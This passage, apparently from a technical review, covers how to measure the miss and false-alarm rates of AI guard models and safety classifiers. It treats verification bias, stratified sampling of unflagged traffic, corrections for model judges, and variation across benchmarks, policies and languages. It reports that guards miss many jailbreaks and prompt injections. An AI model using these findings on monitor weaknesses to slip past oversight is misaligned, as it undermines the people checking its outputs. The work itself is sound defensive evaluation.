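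A tester can check for this problem by labelling the same sample twice, once under the developer's policy and once under the site's. If the classifier ranks well under the developer's labels but poorly under the site's, the policies differ in ways that affect the ranking, and adjusting for prevalence will not help. If it ranks well under both, with a calibration slope near 1 and an intercept far below zero, lower prevalence is the likelier explanation.

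## How can errors be counted in live traffic, where the true labels are unknown?

All the measures in the previous section need a label for every item in the sample. In live traffic these labels don't exist until someone reads the conversations, and reviewers mostly read the ones the classifier flagged, because those need a decision. Their verdicts show how many flags are right, but not how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

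### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences whether anyone checks the patient's true condition. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors check only the positive results, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. Three-quarters of those with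 abnormal scans had one, so the 50 detected cancers represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

A moderation team that reads only flagged conversations has no equivalent of the 40 biopsies. Its records contain no missed cases, so recall computed from them is 100% however bad the classifier is.

User reports do not make up for the missing labels. Many corrections for verification bias, including those that Arifin and Yusof (2025) try to improve in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, assume that only the test result influenced who was checked. Reports break that assumption because someone who receives a threat may report it, but someone who asked for help with a weapon and got it has no reason to.

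### Sampling the unflagged conversations

The remedy is to review some of everything. The tester first gives every conversation a known chance of selection, π, which may differ between conversations but must never be zero. The tester then draws the sample and records π for each conversation drawn. Reviewers label the sample without seeing the scores. Finally, each labelled conversation counts 1/π times, so one that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection stands for 500. The estimated recall is

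recall = sum of 1/π over flagged harmful items / sum of 1/π over all harmful items.

The false-alarm rate follows in the same way from the harmless items. A cervical-screening study in India, *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, used such weights to make 670 women with biopsy results represent all 2,331 in the study. Social media companies use a similar method to measure the prevalence of violating content. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, Facebook (2019) describes labelling a sample of all the content people see.

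Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations. The classifier flags 500, and reviewers find that 400 of those are harmful, so 80% of flags are correct. The reviewers also label a random sample of 2,000 of the 999,500 unflagged conversations and find one harmful. At that rate, the classifier missed about 500 harmful conversations, so its estimated recall is 400/900, or 44%.

The estimate is almost worthless by itself. If the reviewers had found no harmful conversation, estimated recall would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 29%. The exact 95% interval for one in 2,000, which comes from the binomial distribution, runs from about 13 misses to about 2,800, and recall could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 97%. (The usual approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give a lower limit of minus 480 misses.)

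Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. The table assumes that reviewers keep finding one harmful conversation in every 2,000.

| Unflagged conversations labelled | Harmful ones found | 95% interval for misses | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 13 to 2,800 | 13% to 97% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 240 to 920 | 30% to 63% |
| 192,000 | 96 | 405 to 610 | 40% to 50% |

The number of harmful conversations found matters far more than the number labelled. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had their true condition checked. Even after the standard correction, the AUROC was about as uncertain as in a study of 100 people who were all checked.

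### Sampling by score

Most unflagged conversations are obviously harmless, so labelling a random sample of them wastes effort. If the classifier ranks conversations reasonably well, most of its misses have scores just below the threshold. The tester can therefore divide the traffic into score bands, called strata, and label a larger share of the conversations in bands where harm is more likely. The reviewers in the example could allocate the same 2,000 labels this way.

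| Part of the traffic | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 10,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| Unflagged, all others | 989,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 989.5 | 0 |

The 45 harmful conversations imply between 330 and 600 misses in the upper band. Recall is therefore at most about 55%, whereas the simple random sample was still consistent with a recall of 97%.

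The lower limit has not improved, however. Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000 low-scoring ones is compatible with as many as 3,600 misses among the 989,500. To show with 95% confidence that this band holds fewer than 100, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 of its conversations and find none harmful. Sampling by score counts near misses efficiently, but finding harmful conversations that the classifier gives very low scores still takes a lot of labeling. A second classifier with different weaknesses can help, because it may give high scores to some of the conversations the first one missed.

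Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested the method for platforms that must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under European law. With simple random sampling, they calculate, measuring a 0.1% rate of missed violations to within a fifth of its value takes 95,941 labels. Their procedure divides the unflagged items into bands of equal size, labels a small pilot sample in each, and then assigns the remaining labels in proportion to

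size of band × standard deviation of the labels in it.

In a case study of personal attacks in six Reddit communities, this method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. The savings were modest partly because attacks were fairly common, at 1.5% to 7% of visible comments. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain for a model that finds paragraphs on topics such as wages. In simulations with 60 items from each of ten score bands, the spread of the recall estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling.

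A poor risk score makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because the weights correct for the uneven selection. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) checked this by simulation for a system that the image-sharing service Pinterest runs every day. The system selects content with a probability roughly proportional to the number of views times a risk score. When they made the scores much worse, the error in the average estimate stayed below 0.3%, while the interval became 63% wider. In production, sampling by risk score finds 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

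But a tester can rely too heavily on the score. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power in the selection formula, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A harmful item with a low score then has a very small chance of selection, and if it is drawn, its very large weight dominates the estimate.

### Whose labels?

So far this section has treated reviewers' labels as the truth, but reviewers disagree. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset for studying such disagreement. It includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 American raters of different ages and ethnic groups, had each rate every conversation, and dropped 19 raters for careless work.

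The majority label from these raters differed from the trust-and-safety experts' label on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. A classifier that reproduced every expert label would therefore make 30 false alarms and four misses per 100 conversations when scored against the majority label. These conversations were provocative by design, so the disagreement is probably smaller in ordinary traffic.

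Agreement also varied with the raters' background. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard index of reliability, but White raters agreed most by two simpler measures, such as the share choosing the most popular answer. Two sites that hire raters from different groups could therefore report different miss rates for the same classifier on the same messages.

Most projects use three to five raters per item, and panels this small add chance variation to the labels. If 40% of all potential raters would call a conversation unsafe, the majority of a large panel will almost always label it safe, but the majority of three random raters will label it unsafe 35% of the time. Testers can at least keep the individual votes and recompute the error rates on only the items where nearly all raters agreed.

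The DICES figures don't carry over to biology or chemistry. The DICES experts specialised in content safety, and the most common topics were race, politics and gender, on which lay opinion has some legitimacy. Whether a protocol would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen is a factual question that most lay raters cannot answer. They may well label a vaccine researcher's question harmful because it names a virus, and label a routine-sounding equipment request harmless when a virologist would find it alarming. A tester who can't afford specialists for every label could have them relabel a random sample from each lay category, including the items that lay raters called harmless. Checking only the items that lay raters called harmful would reintroduce verification bias.

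### Correcting a model judge

Many companies now use language models to do the labelling. Dobi and colleagues put the saving at about 95% of the cost of human review. A model used this way, often called a judge, also makes errors. When harm is rare, its false alarms can outnumber the harmful items, just as a classifier's can.

With judge recall *r*, judge false-alarm rate *f* and true share θ, the share that the judge calls harmful is

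*P* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests:

θ = (*P* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose a judge labels 150 of 10,000 unflagged conversations as harmful. On conversations that people have also labelled, it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The corrected share of harmful conversations is (0.015 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.56%, which is about 56 conversations instead of 150.

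The estimate depends heavily on the judge's 1% false-alarm rate. If the rate were really 1.4%, the formula would give only about 11 harmful conversations, and at 1.6% it would give a negative number. To measure a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations, which removes much of the reason for using a judge. When harm is this rare, it is often better to use the judge to choose which conversations people read. Its false alarms then take up reviewers' time but do not affect the estimate. Reviewers still need to read a random sample of the conversations the judge did not flag, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

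Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out an interval for the corrected share that includes the uncertainty in *r* and *f*. In their simulations, it contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the raw share almost never did. They also derived a condition for when a corrected judge beats having people label the same number of random items. Under their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes and reads unlimited traffic must be right about 85% of the time when half the items are harmful, and just over 99% of the time when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a public comparison of chatbots, though one was on an easier task.

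### When the judge's errors differ between sites

The correction fails badly when the judge is worse at one site than another and the tester uses the same *r* and *f* for both. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are harmful at each of two sites, and the judge catches 90% of them at both. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations at the first site and 2% at the second, perhaps because toxicologists use the second. With the first site's error rates, the formula gives the correct 0.5% for the first site but 1.6% for the second, which then seems to have about three times as much harm even though the sites differ only in the judge's false-positive rate.

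*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of this kind in real data. Two language models answered the same biology exam questions, and one was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. Two judges graded the answers, and both graded the weaker model's answers much more accurately. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it put the better model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. The intervals for both corrected gaps excluded zero. The uncorrected estimates also put the better model behind, by 13 and 12 points, but were closer to the truth. This matters for response classifiers because the model they screen can differ between sites.

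Fiedler recommends reporting *r* − *f* for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. The correction divides any mismatch in the judge's errors by *r* − *f*, so a mismatch distorts the result most when the judge is weak. Even when the difference is small, a shared correction can be biased. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check gave no clear warning, but the shared correction still favoured one of them by 6 to 9 points.

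### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels on a random sample of the site's own traffic and uses the judge to make them more precise. In the version called PPI++,

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share in all traffic − judge's share in sample).

Suppose people call 0.8% of a sample harmful. The judge calls 1.8% of the same sample harmful but only 1.5% of all traffic, which suggests that the sample contains too many harmful items by chance. With λ at 1, the estimate falls to 0.5%. PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ moves towards zero and the estimate returns to the one from the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes unstable. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right with both judges but overstated its size, at 14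 to 15 points.

The gain is limited when harm is rare. For the judge in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the best λ is about 0.34. Even if this judge labelled unlimited traffic, it would reduce the human labels needed by only about 30%.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the human sample to represent the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the two differ in prevalence, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. Suppose people label a balanced set instead of a random sample. The same judge calls 45.5% of that set harmful, 4.5 points too few. Adding 4.5 points to the 1.5% it reports for live traffic gives 6%, more than ten times the true 0.56%. (If the tester has deliberately oversampled some items and knows by how much, the weights described earlier correct for this.)

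A random human-labelled sample at each site is therefore the safer basis for comparing sites. Using a judge's error rates from elsewhere requires fewer labels, but someone has to check that those rates still hold at the new site. Pinterest has people label a random part of each day's sample for this check. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the judge's false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also treat a sudden rise in prevalence as suspect until the judge has relabelled the same items and experts have checked the most influential ones.

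### Small sites and private conversations

Some sites have too little harmful traffic for any of these methods. Suppose a customer's product carries 20,000 messages a month and one in 10,000 is harmful. Reviewers who read every message would find about two harmful ones a month. If the classifier caught both, the 95% interval for recall would run from 16% to 100%. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points requires about 60 harmful messages, which would take two and a half years to collect. The developer will probably have replaced the classifier by then.

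The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure. If the classifier flagged 20 of 2,000 messages that reviewers labeled harmless, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 1.5%. A small site can therefore measure its own false-alarm rate, but it needs evidence from elsewhere about missed harmful messages. It can also send harmful test messages through its system, although this measures recall only on the attacks its testers thought of.

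Privacy rules can prevent sampling even where there is enough traffic. Wei and colleagues had to justify their study as processing of personal data under European law, even though the Reddit comments they used were already public. Pinterest's system labels content without user identities and limits how long it keeps the samples. Private conversations are harder to protect this way, because the text itself may reveal who wrote it. A site that must delete conversations after a month can keep the scores, labels and selection probabilities, but it cannot relabel the text when its policy changes.

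If a contract forbids reviewers to read a customer's unflagged conversations, those conversations can't be sampled, and no weighting can make other customers' conversations represent them. Hospitals and law firms may be especially likely to insist on such a clause, and their traffic is unlike that of a game chat. The customer might let a model judge read the conversations instead, but the judge's error rates on them would be unknown, because measuring those rates requires people to read some of the same conversations.

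## How much does performance change between test sets and content policies?

A site that cannot read its own traffic has to rely on published tests. Most of these use public collections of labelled prompts and responses, and the same guard model can look reliable on one collection and poor on another. The guard's weaknesses explain only some of this variation, which also depends on the mix of items in each collection, the policy behind its labels, labelling errors, and whether the developer trained the guard on similar text.

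### Calibration on twelve public test sets

Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guard models on twelve public test sets. The table shows the ECE of WildGuard and two versions of Llama-Guard on the seven sets that contain users' prompts.

| Test set | Harmless / harmful prompts | WildGuard | Llama-Guard | Llama-Guard3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,491 / 362 | 19.8% | 11.0% | 14.5% |
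| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 / 522 | 33.8% | 9.0% | 13.9% |
| WildGuardMix | 971 / 754 | 19.7% | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| XSTest | 250 / 200 | 5.0% | 20.5% | 13.9% |
| Aegis | 126 / 233 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 / 100 | 4.4% | 32.6% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 0 / 239 | 6.3% | 68.1% | 8.8% |

Across test sets, WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, and Llama-Guard's from 9.0% to 68.1%. WildGuard's error was highest on OpenAI Moderation, the set on which Llama-Guard's was lowest.

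The last two sets contain no harmless prompts. On such a set "harmful" is always the right answer, so accuracy is the same thing as recall, and the ECE measures little more than the gap between the guard's confidence and its recall. If Llama-Guard was overconfident throughout, as guard models usually are, its 68.1% on HarmBench means that it caught at most 32% of the prompts. (Some of them ask for copyrighted text, which a guard built to recognise violence or drug dealing may have no reason to flag.)

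SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that called everything harmful with complete certainty would have an ECE of zero on them. One correction that Liu and colleagues tried has nearly this effect. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that the guard assigns to that label for a blank prompt. WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of being safe to a blank prompt, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm for every prompt by about 200. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1% on HarmBench, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are harmless.

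The two all-harmful sets also affect the ranking of the guards. Averaged over all seven test sets, WildGuard has the lowest ECE, at 14.4%, and Llama-Guard the highest, at 28.5%. Without the two all-harmful sets, Aegis-Guard-Permissive, a guard from NVIDIA, has the lowest average, at 15.5%, while WildGuard averages 18.1% and Llama-Guard 19.7%.

Even on mixed sets, the share of harmful prompts can change the ECE by itself. Suppose a guard assigns 95% confidence to every verdict, misses 40% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It is right 95% of the time on a set of only harmless prompts, for an ECE of zero, and 60% of the time on a set of only harmful prompts, for an ECE of 35%. With ToxicChat's mix, in which 13% of prompts are harmful, the ECE would be about 4.5%. Llama-Guard's results roughly follow this pattern. Its ECE is lowest on the two sets with the smallest share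 of harmful prompts and highest on the two that contain only harmful prompts.

Liu and colleagues also compared the guards' results on responses written by ten different models. Llama-Guard3's ECE ranged from 17.1% on responses from Qwen to 36.5% on responses from Koala. But each model supplied only 33 to 69 responses. If the guard's accuracy were 70% for all ten models, sampling error alone would typically produce a spread of about 19 points, which matches the observed range. The original Llama-Guard's range, from 10.5% to 49.4%, is twice as wide and harder to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards generalise poorly when they are trained on responses from a single model.

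### The same items for every model

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) reports false-alarm rates, miss rates and ECE for each of seven public test sets. Hu drew about 200 items from each set, half harmful and half harmless, and gave the same items to six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards. The general-purpose models chose A to flag an item or B to leave it alone. The table shows false alarms and misses for three of these models.

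| Test set | What it contains | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | questions with a model's answers | 36% / 13% | 22% / 38% | 7% / 94% |
| XSTest | prompts that look dangerous, half of them safe | 34% / 0% | 36% / 0% | 9% / 16% |
| Ethics | descriptions of moral and immoral acts | 25% / 6% | 43% / 6% | 3% / 79% |
| WildGuard | prompts, some with jailbreaks | 25% / 12% | 28% / 16% | 6% / 31% |
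| Aegis | prompts in many categories of harm | 30% / 6% | 65% / 4% | 41% / 21% |
| ToxiChat | offensive and inoffensive dialogue | 7% / 13% | 27% / 7% | 2% / 66% |
| ToxiGen | statements about social groups | 33% / 2% | 61% / 0% | 1% / 72% |

(ToxiChat is a different collection from ToxicChat in the previous table.)

Mistral-7B's false-alarm rate ranges from 22% on BeaverTails to 65% on Aegis. Each set has only about 100 harmless items, so each rate is uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way, but the 43-point gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

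The models also differ in which test sets are hardest for them. Mistral-7B had its lowest false alarm rate on BeaverTails (22%), while Gemma-2-9B had its highest there (36%), even though Mistral's average rate was higher (40%, against 27% for Gemma). A company that compared only the averages would wrongly expect fewer false alarms from Gemma on BeaverTails. One classifier's poor performance at a site is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform there.

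OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items on average and 94% on BeaverTails, but it had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, 12.7% over all items pooled. It was right 68% of the time and its average confidence was about 80%, a smaller gap than the other models had. Its ECE was 6.3% on harmless items and 31.0% on harmful ones, so the pooled figure understates its miscalibration on the items where errors matter most for a safety filter. Pooling also lets overconfidence on one test set cancel underconfidence on another. The average of the seven sets' separate ECEs is slightly lower for Gemma-2-9B (17.1%) than for OLMo (17.2%).

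The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but two of them missed far more harmful content. Hu excluded the Ethics set from this comparison because the guards' policies do not cover acts merely for being immoral.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
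| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

### Guard models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Safety Reconstructed*, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and tries to reconstruct them twice, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It then compares how well each attempt fits the real words, instead of predicting a label from the text.

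LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 guards compared, at 8.8% over seven test sets, while the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 1.9% on a set of responses to XSTest prompts to 16.0% on OpenAI Moderation, and Qwen3Guard's ranged from 3.2% to 26.9% on the same two sets. All 13 guards had an ECE of at least 16% on at least one set.

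One of the seven test sets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 7% of these prompts, LLaDA-Guard 12%, Qwen3Guard 20%, WildGuard 23% and a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian 72%.

Both calibration studies tested WildGuard and Llama-Guard3 on four of the same public sets, but they reported different ECEs. For WildGuard, Liu and colleagues reported 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation and 19.8% on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues reported 20.6% and 8.0%. The later study, by Lek and colleagues, reported the lower value in all eight comparisons, which suggests a difference in method rather than chance. However, both studies ranked the four sets in the same order for WildGuard, and both found that Llama-Guard3 was worst calibrated on BeaverTails. The variation between sets therefore seems reproducible,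 although ECEs cannot be compared between the two papers.

Guards perform worse on security attacks. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 public test sets that include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or email to take control of the model reading it. On average, Qwen3Guard missed 46% of the harmful items, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard 49%, and Granite Guardian 59%, with false-alarm rates of 6% to 10%. Some of these misses probably reflect the guards' intended use, since a guard designed to detect harmful content may not flag a hidden request to forward an email.

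### The same harm in a different format

A guard may detect a harmful request typed by a user but miss the same request in the record of an AI agent's actions. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on one set of agent records and two sets that require the guard to apply a policy supplied with each item. Every public guard tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of the three sets.

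They then took 1,000 safety cases from public sets, had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation and as agent records, and trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on all the versions. On the three new sets, its F1 rose by an average of 45 points and its ECE fell by 35. Such a large improvement from 1,000 cases suggests that unfamiliar formats caused many of the original errors. The rise in F1 is less impressive than it sounds, because a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 67 on a set in which half the items are harmful. The fall in ECE is better evidence that the guard learned something useful.

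Even in ordinary chat, the prompt shown with a response can change how a guard judges that response. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones, and asked each guard to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. A response classifier that is swayed by the prompt would raise many false alarms at a site where many users ask for harmful things and the model properly refuses.

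### Different policies

ShieldGemma's narrow content policy explains its 50% miss rate more simply than poor pattern recognition does. The policy covers four types of harm, while BeaverTails covers fourteen, and Hu found that ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. For a company whose own policy covers the same four types, 50% is much too high an estimate of the miss rate.

Policies can also differ in how severe content must be to count as harmful. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones better than LLaDA-Guard did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 compared with 0.85. But its F1 at the default threshold was lower, 0.69 compared with 0.78. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, so it may have flagged milder content than ToxicChat's annotators did. A higher threshold could correct much of that.

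No threshold helps when two policies require different verdicts on the same item. For example, a policy for medical education may allow a picture of an exposed body that a policy for a children's service forbids. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests such conflicts with a benchmark that pairs 265 images with an average of between seven and eight policies each, for 2,000 test items. Of these images, 262 are allowed under some policies and blocked under others.

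Three models first described each image in neutral terms, recording, for example, whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied the rules to the majority description to produce the label, so an image's label changes only when the rules do. People who judged the items without seeing the labels agreed with them 89% of the time, so even a perfect reader of the rules might not score 100%.

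The six specialised guards that Song and colleagues tested had accuracies between 47% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from a guard that ignores the rules. The test judges each image under one set of rules that allows it and another that blocks it, so a guard that gives the same verdict both times is right half the time. Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 51% and scored only 1.6 out of 100 on a separate measure of whether a model correctly changes its verdict when the rules change. The general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did better, at 68% and 74% accuracy, but were still well below the human figure.

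Song and colleagues also trained a guard on pairs of this kind. The larger version reached 86% accuracy on the types of policy it had met in training and 70% on new ones, while the smaller version fell from 87% to 61%. The new policies were not harder, since humans scored 90% on them and 88% on the familiar ones, and Gemini scored 78% and 70%. A guard can evidently learn to follow the types of policy it was trained on without learning to follow policies in general. This result comes from images, and a text guard might do better or worse. Even so, a company that writes its own rules into a guard's instructions should check that changing the rules changes the verdicts.

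### Doubtful labels and the wording of the test

Some apparent differences between sites come from the labels. To check the labels in six of the seven sets, Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each set. On five sets, both models agreed closely with the existing labels. On Aegis, one model disagreed with about four of the 25 labels and the other with about five, although the two models nearly always agreed with each other.

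If most of the disputed Aegis items are ones that the dataset labels harmless, even a perfect classifier would appear to raise many false alarms there. OLMo-2-7B's results suggest this, because it rarely flags anything and flagged at most 9% of the harmless items on every other set, but flagged 41% on Aegis. However, twenty-five items are too few to be conclusive, and the two judges may make the same mistakes. Mistral-7B's 65% false-alarm rate on Aegis is also too high for doubtful labels alone to explain. Even without Aegis, its rates would range from 22% to 61%.

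The wording of the question can affect results more than the choice of test set. Hu swapped the answer letters for four general-purpose models on three test sets, so that A meant leaving the item alone and B meant flagging it. On Ethics, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral acts and wrongly flagged 3% of the others before the swap, but missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73% after it. On XSTest, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% after the swap, and from 97% to 49% when Hu reworded the instruction but kept the original letters.

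These are general-purpose models answering a multiple-choice question, and a dedicated guard with a fixed template is less exposed to the problem. But when a company makes a safety classifier by writing instructions for a general-purpose model, the instructions are part of the classifier. Two sites that word them differently are using different classifiers, so comparing their results doesn't show how one classifier performs in two places.

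### Overlap with training data

Good results on a public set may mean only that the developer trained on text from the same source. In Hu's comparison, the two guards with the lowest miss rates, WildGuard and Aegis, are also the only two known to have trained on data from one of the test sets. This overlap cannot explain their whole advantage. Even if each had missed nothing on its own set, the average miss rate over the other five would be 13% for WildGuard and 20% for Aegis, both well below Llama Guard 3's 34.5%. Training on data from the same source does not guarantee good calibration either. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an ECE of 19.7% on the test portion of its own dataset, higher than its average across all seven prompt sets.

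Some overlaps are less obvious because public sets reuse prompts from one another. BeaverTails and the first version of Aegis both take prompts from the earlier HH-RLHF collection, and SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard partly on the second version of Aegis and count BeaverTails and SafeRLHF as two of their held-out sets. These two sets may be less new to the guard than "held-out" suggests, and they are certainly not two independent sites.

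The evaluation of the guard that Pham and colleagues trained has a similar weakness. They report that the guard lost almost no performance on standard tests of prompts and responses, but its 1,000 training cases came from WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which are all among those tests. Its results on agent records and supplied policies are more informative.

### Are public test sets sites at all?

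The main objection to all this evidence is that public test sets such as XSTest differ from the traffic a deployed guard handles. The sets are small, mostly in English and mostly limited to a single exchange. Items are often chosen because they are difficult. In many sets about half the items are harmful, while a real service may receive one harmful message in ten thousand. A false-alarm rate of 36% on prompts written to cause false alarms therefore does not predict the rate on ordinary traffic.

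Expected calibration error (ECE) measured on a balanced test set does not carry over to a site where harm is rare, and even miss and false-alarm rates depend on the mix of easy and difficult items that the benchmark's author chose. The range of results across public test sets is therefore a poor estimate of the range across real sites. It could be too wide, because ordinary messages are mostly easy to classify, or too narrow, because real sites also differ in their users' language and profession.

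Comparisons within each study are stronger evidence that performance varies. Hu's models all received the same items, but their ranking still changed from one test set to another. Song and colleagues changed only the rules applied to each image, and Lek and colleagues changed only the prompt paired with each response. In each case, the change in performance had an identifiable cause that also exists outside benchmarks, since real services have different rules and users. Differences in ordinary traffic can also change performance, as with the monitors whose false alarms at least doubled between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

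Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft accept that public results may predict performance in production poorly, so they looked for another way to predict it at sites where nobody is allowed to read the traffic. They trained a second model on labelled public data to predict whether a guard's verdict on an item was correct, and tested it each time on a dataset left out of training. The best versions were right about Qwen3Guard's verdicts 79% of the time, compared with 68% for trusting every verdict. But among the versions that gave probabilities, even the best had an expected calibration error of about 21%. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to choose which verdicts need a second look, and advise against using it to estimate a guard's accuracy at a new site.

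## How much does performance change between languages and groups of people?

Most of the test sets in the previous section are in English, and few of them record who wrote each message. A guard model that does well on them may still flag far more harmless messages in Hindi, or in a dialect of English, than in standard English. Researchers found such gaps in classifiers for toxic comments before guard models existed. Recent tests show gaps between languages in guard models too, though many of these tests measure only one kind of error.

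### Identity terms and dialect

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early findings, which mostly concerned false alarms. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can wrongly treat a word for a social group, such as "gay", as a sign of toxicity if the word appears mostly in abusive training examples. A year later, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The annotators were part of the problem, since they called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

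Classifiers seem to struggle more with unfamiliar uses of a word than with rudeness itself. In 2021 Röttger and colleagues tested four models on HateCheck, a set of short cases written to expose particular weaknesses. The models correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless messages in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves or their friends, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contain plenty of harmless swearing and very few reclaimed slurs.

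An overall AUROC can hide such an error, especially if the group is small. Borkan and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore compute three AUROCs for each group. Their groups consist of all messages that mention a certain identity term, but groups could also be defined by dialect or language.

| Measure | Harmful messages come from | Harmless messages come from | What a low value means |
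|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUROC | the group | the group | poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) | everyone else | the group | the group's harmless messages score too high |
| BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | everyone else | the group's harmful messages score too low |

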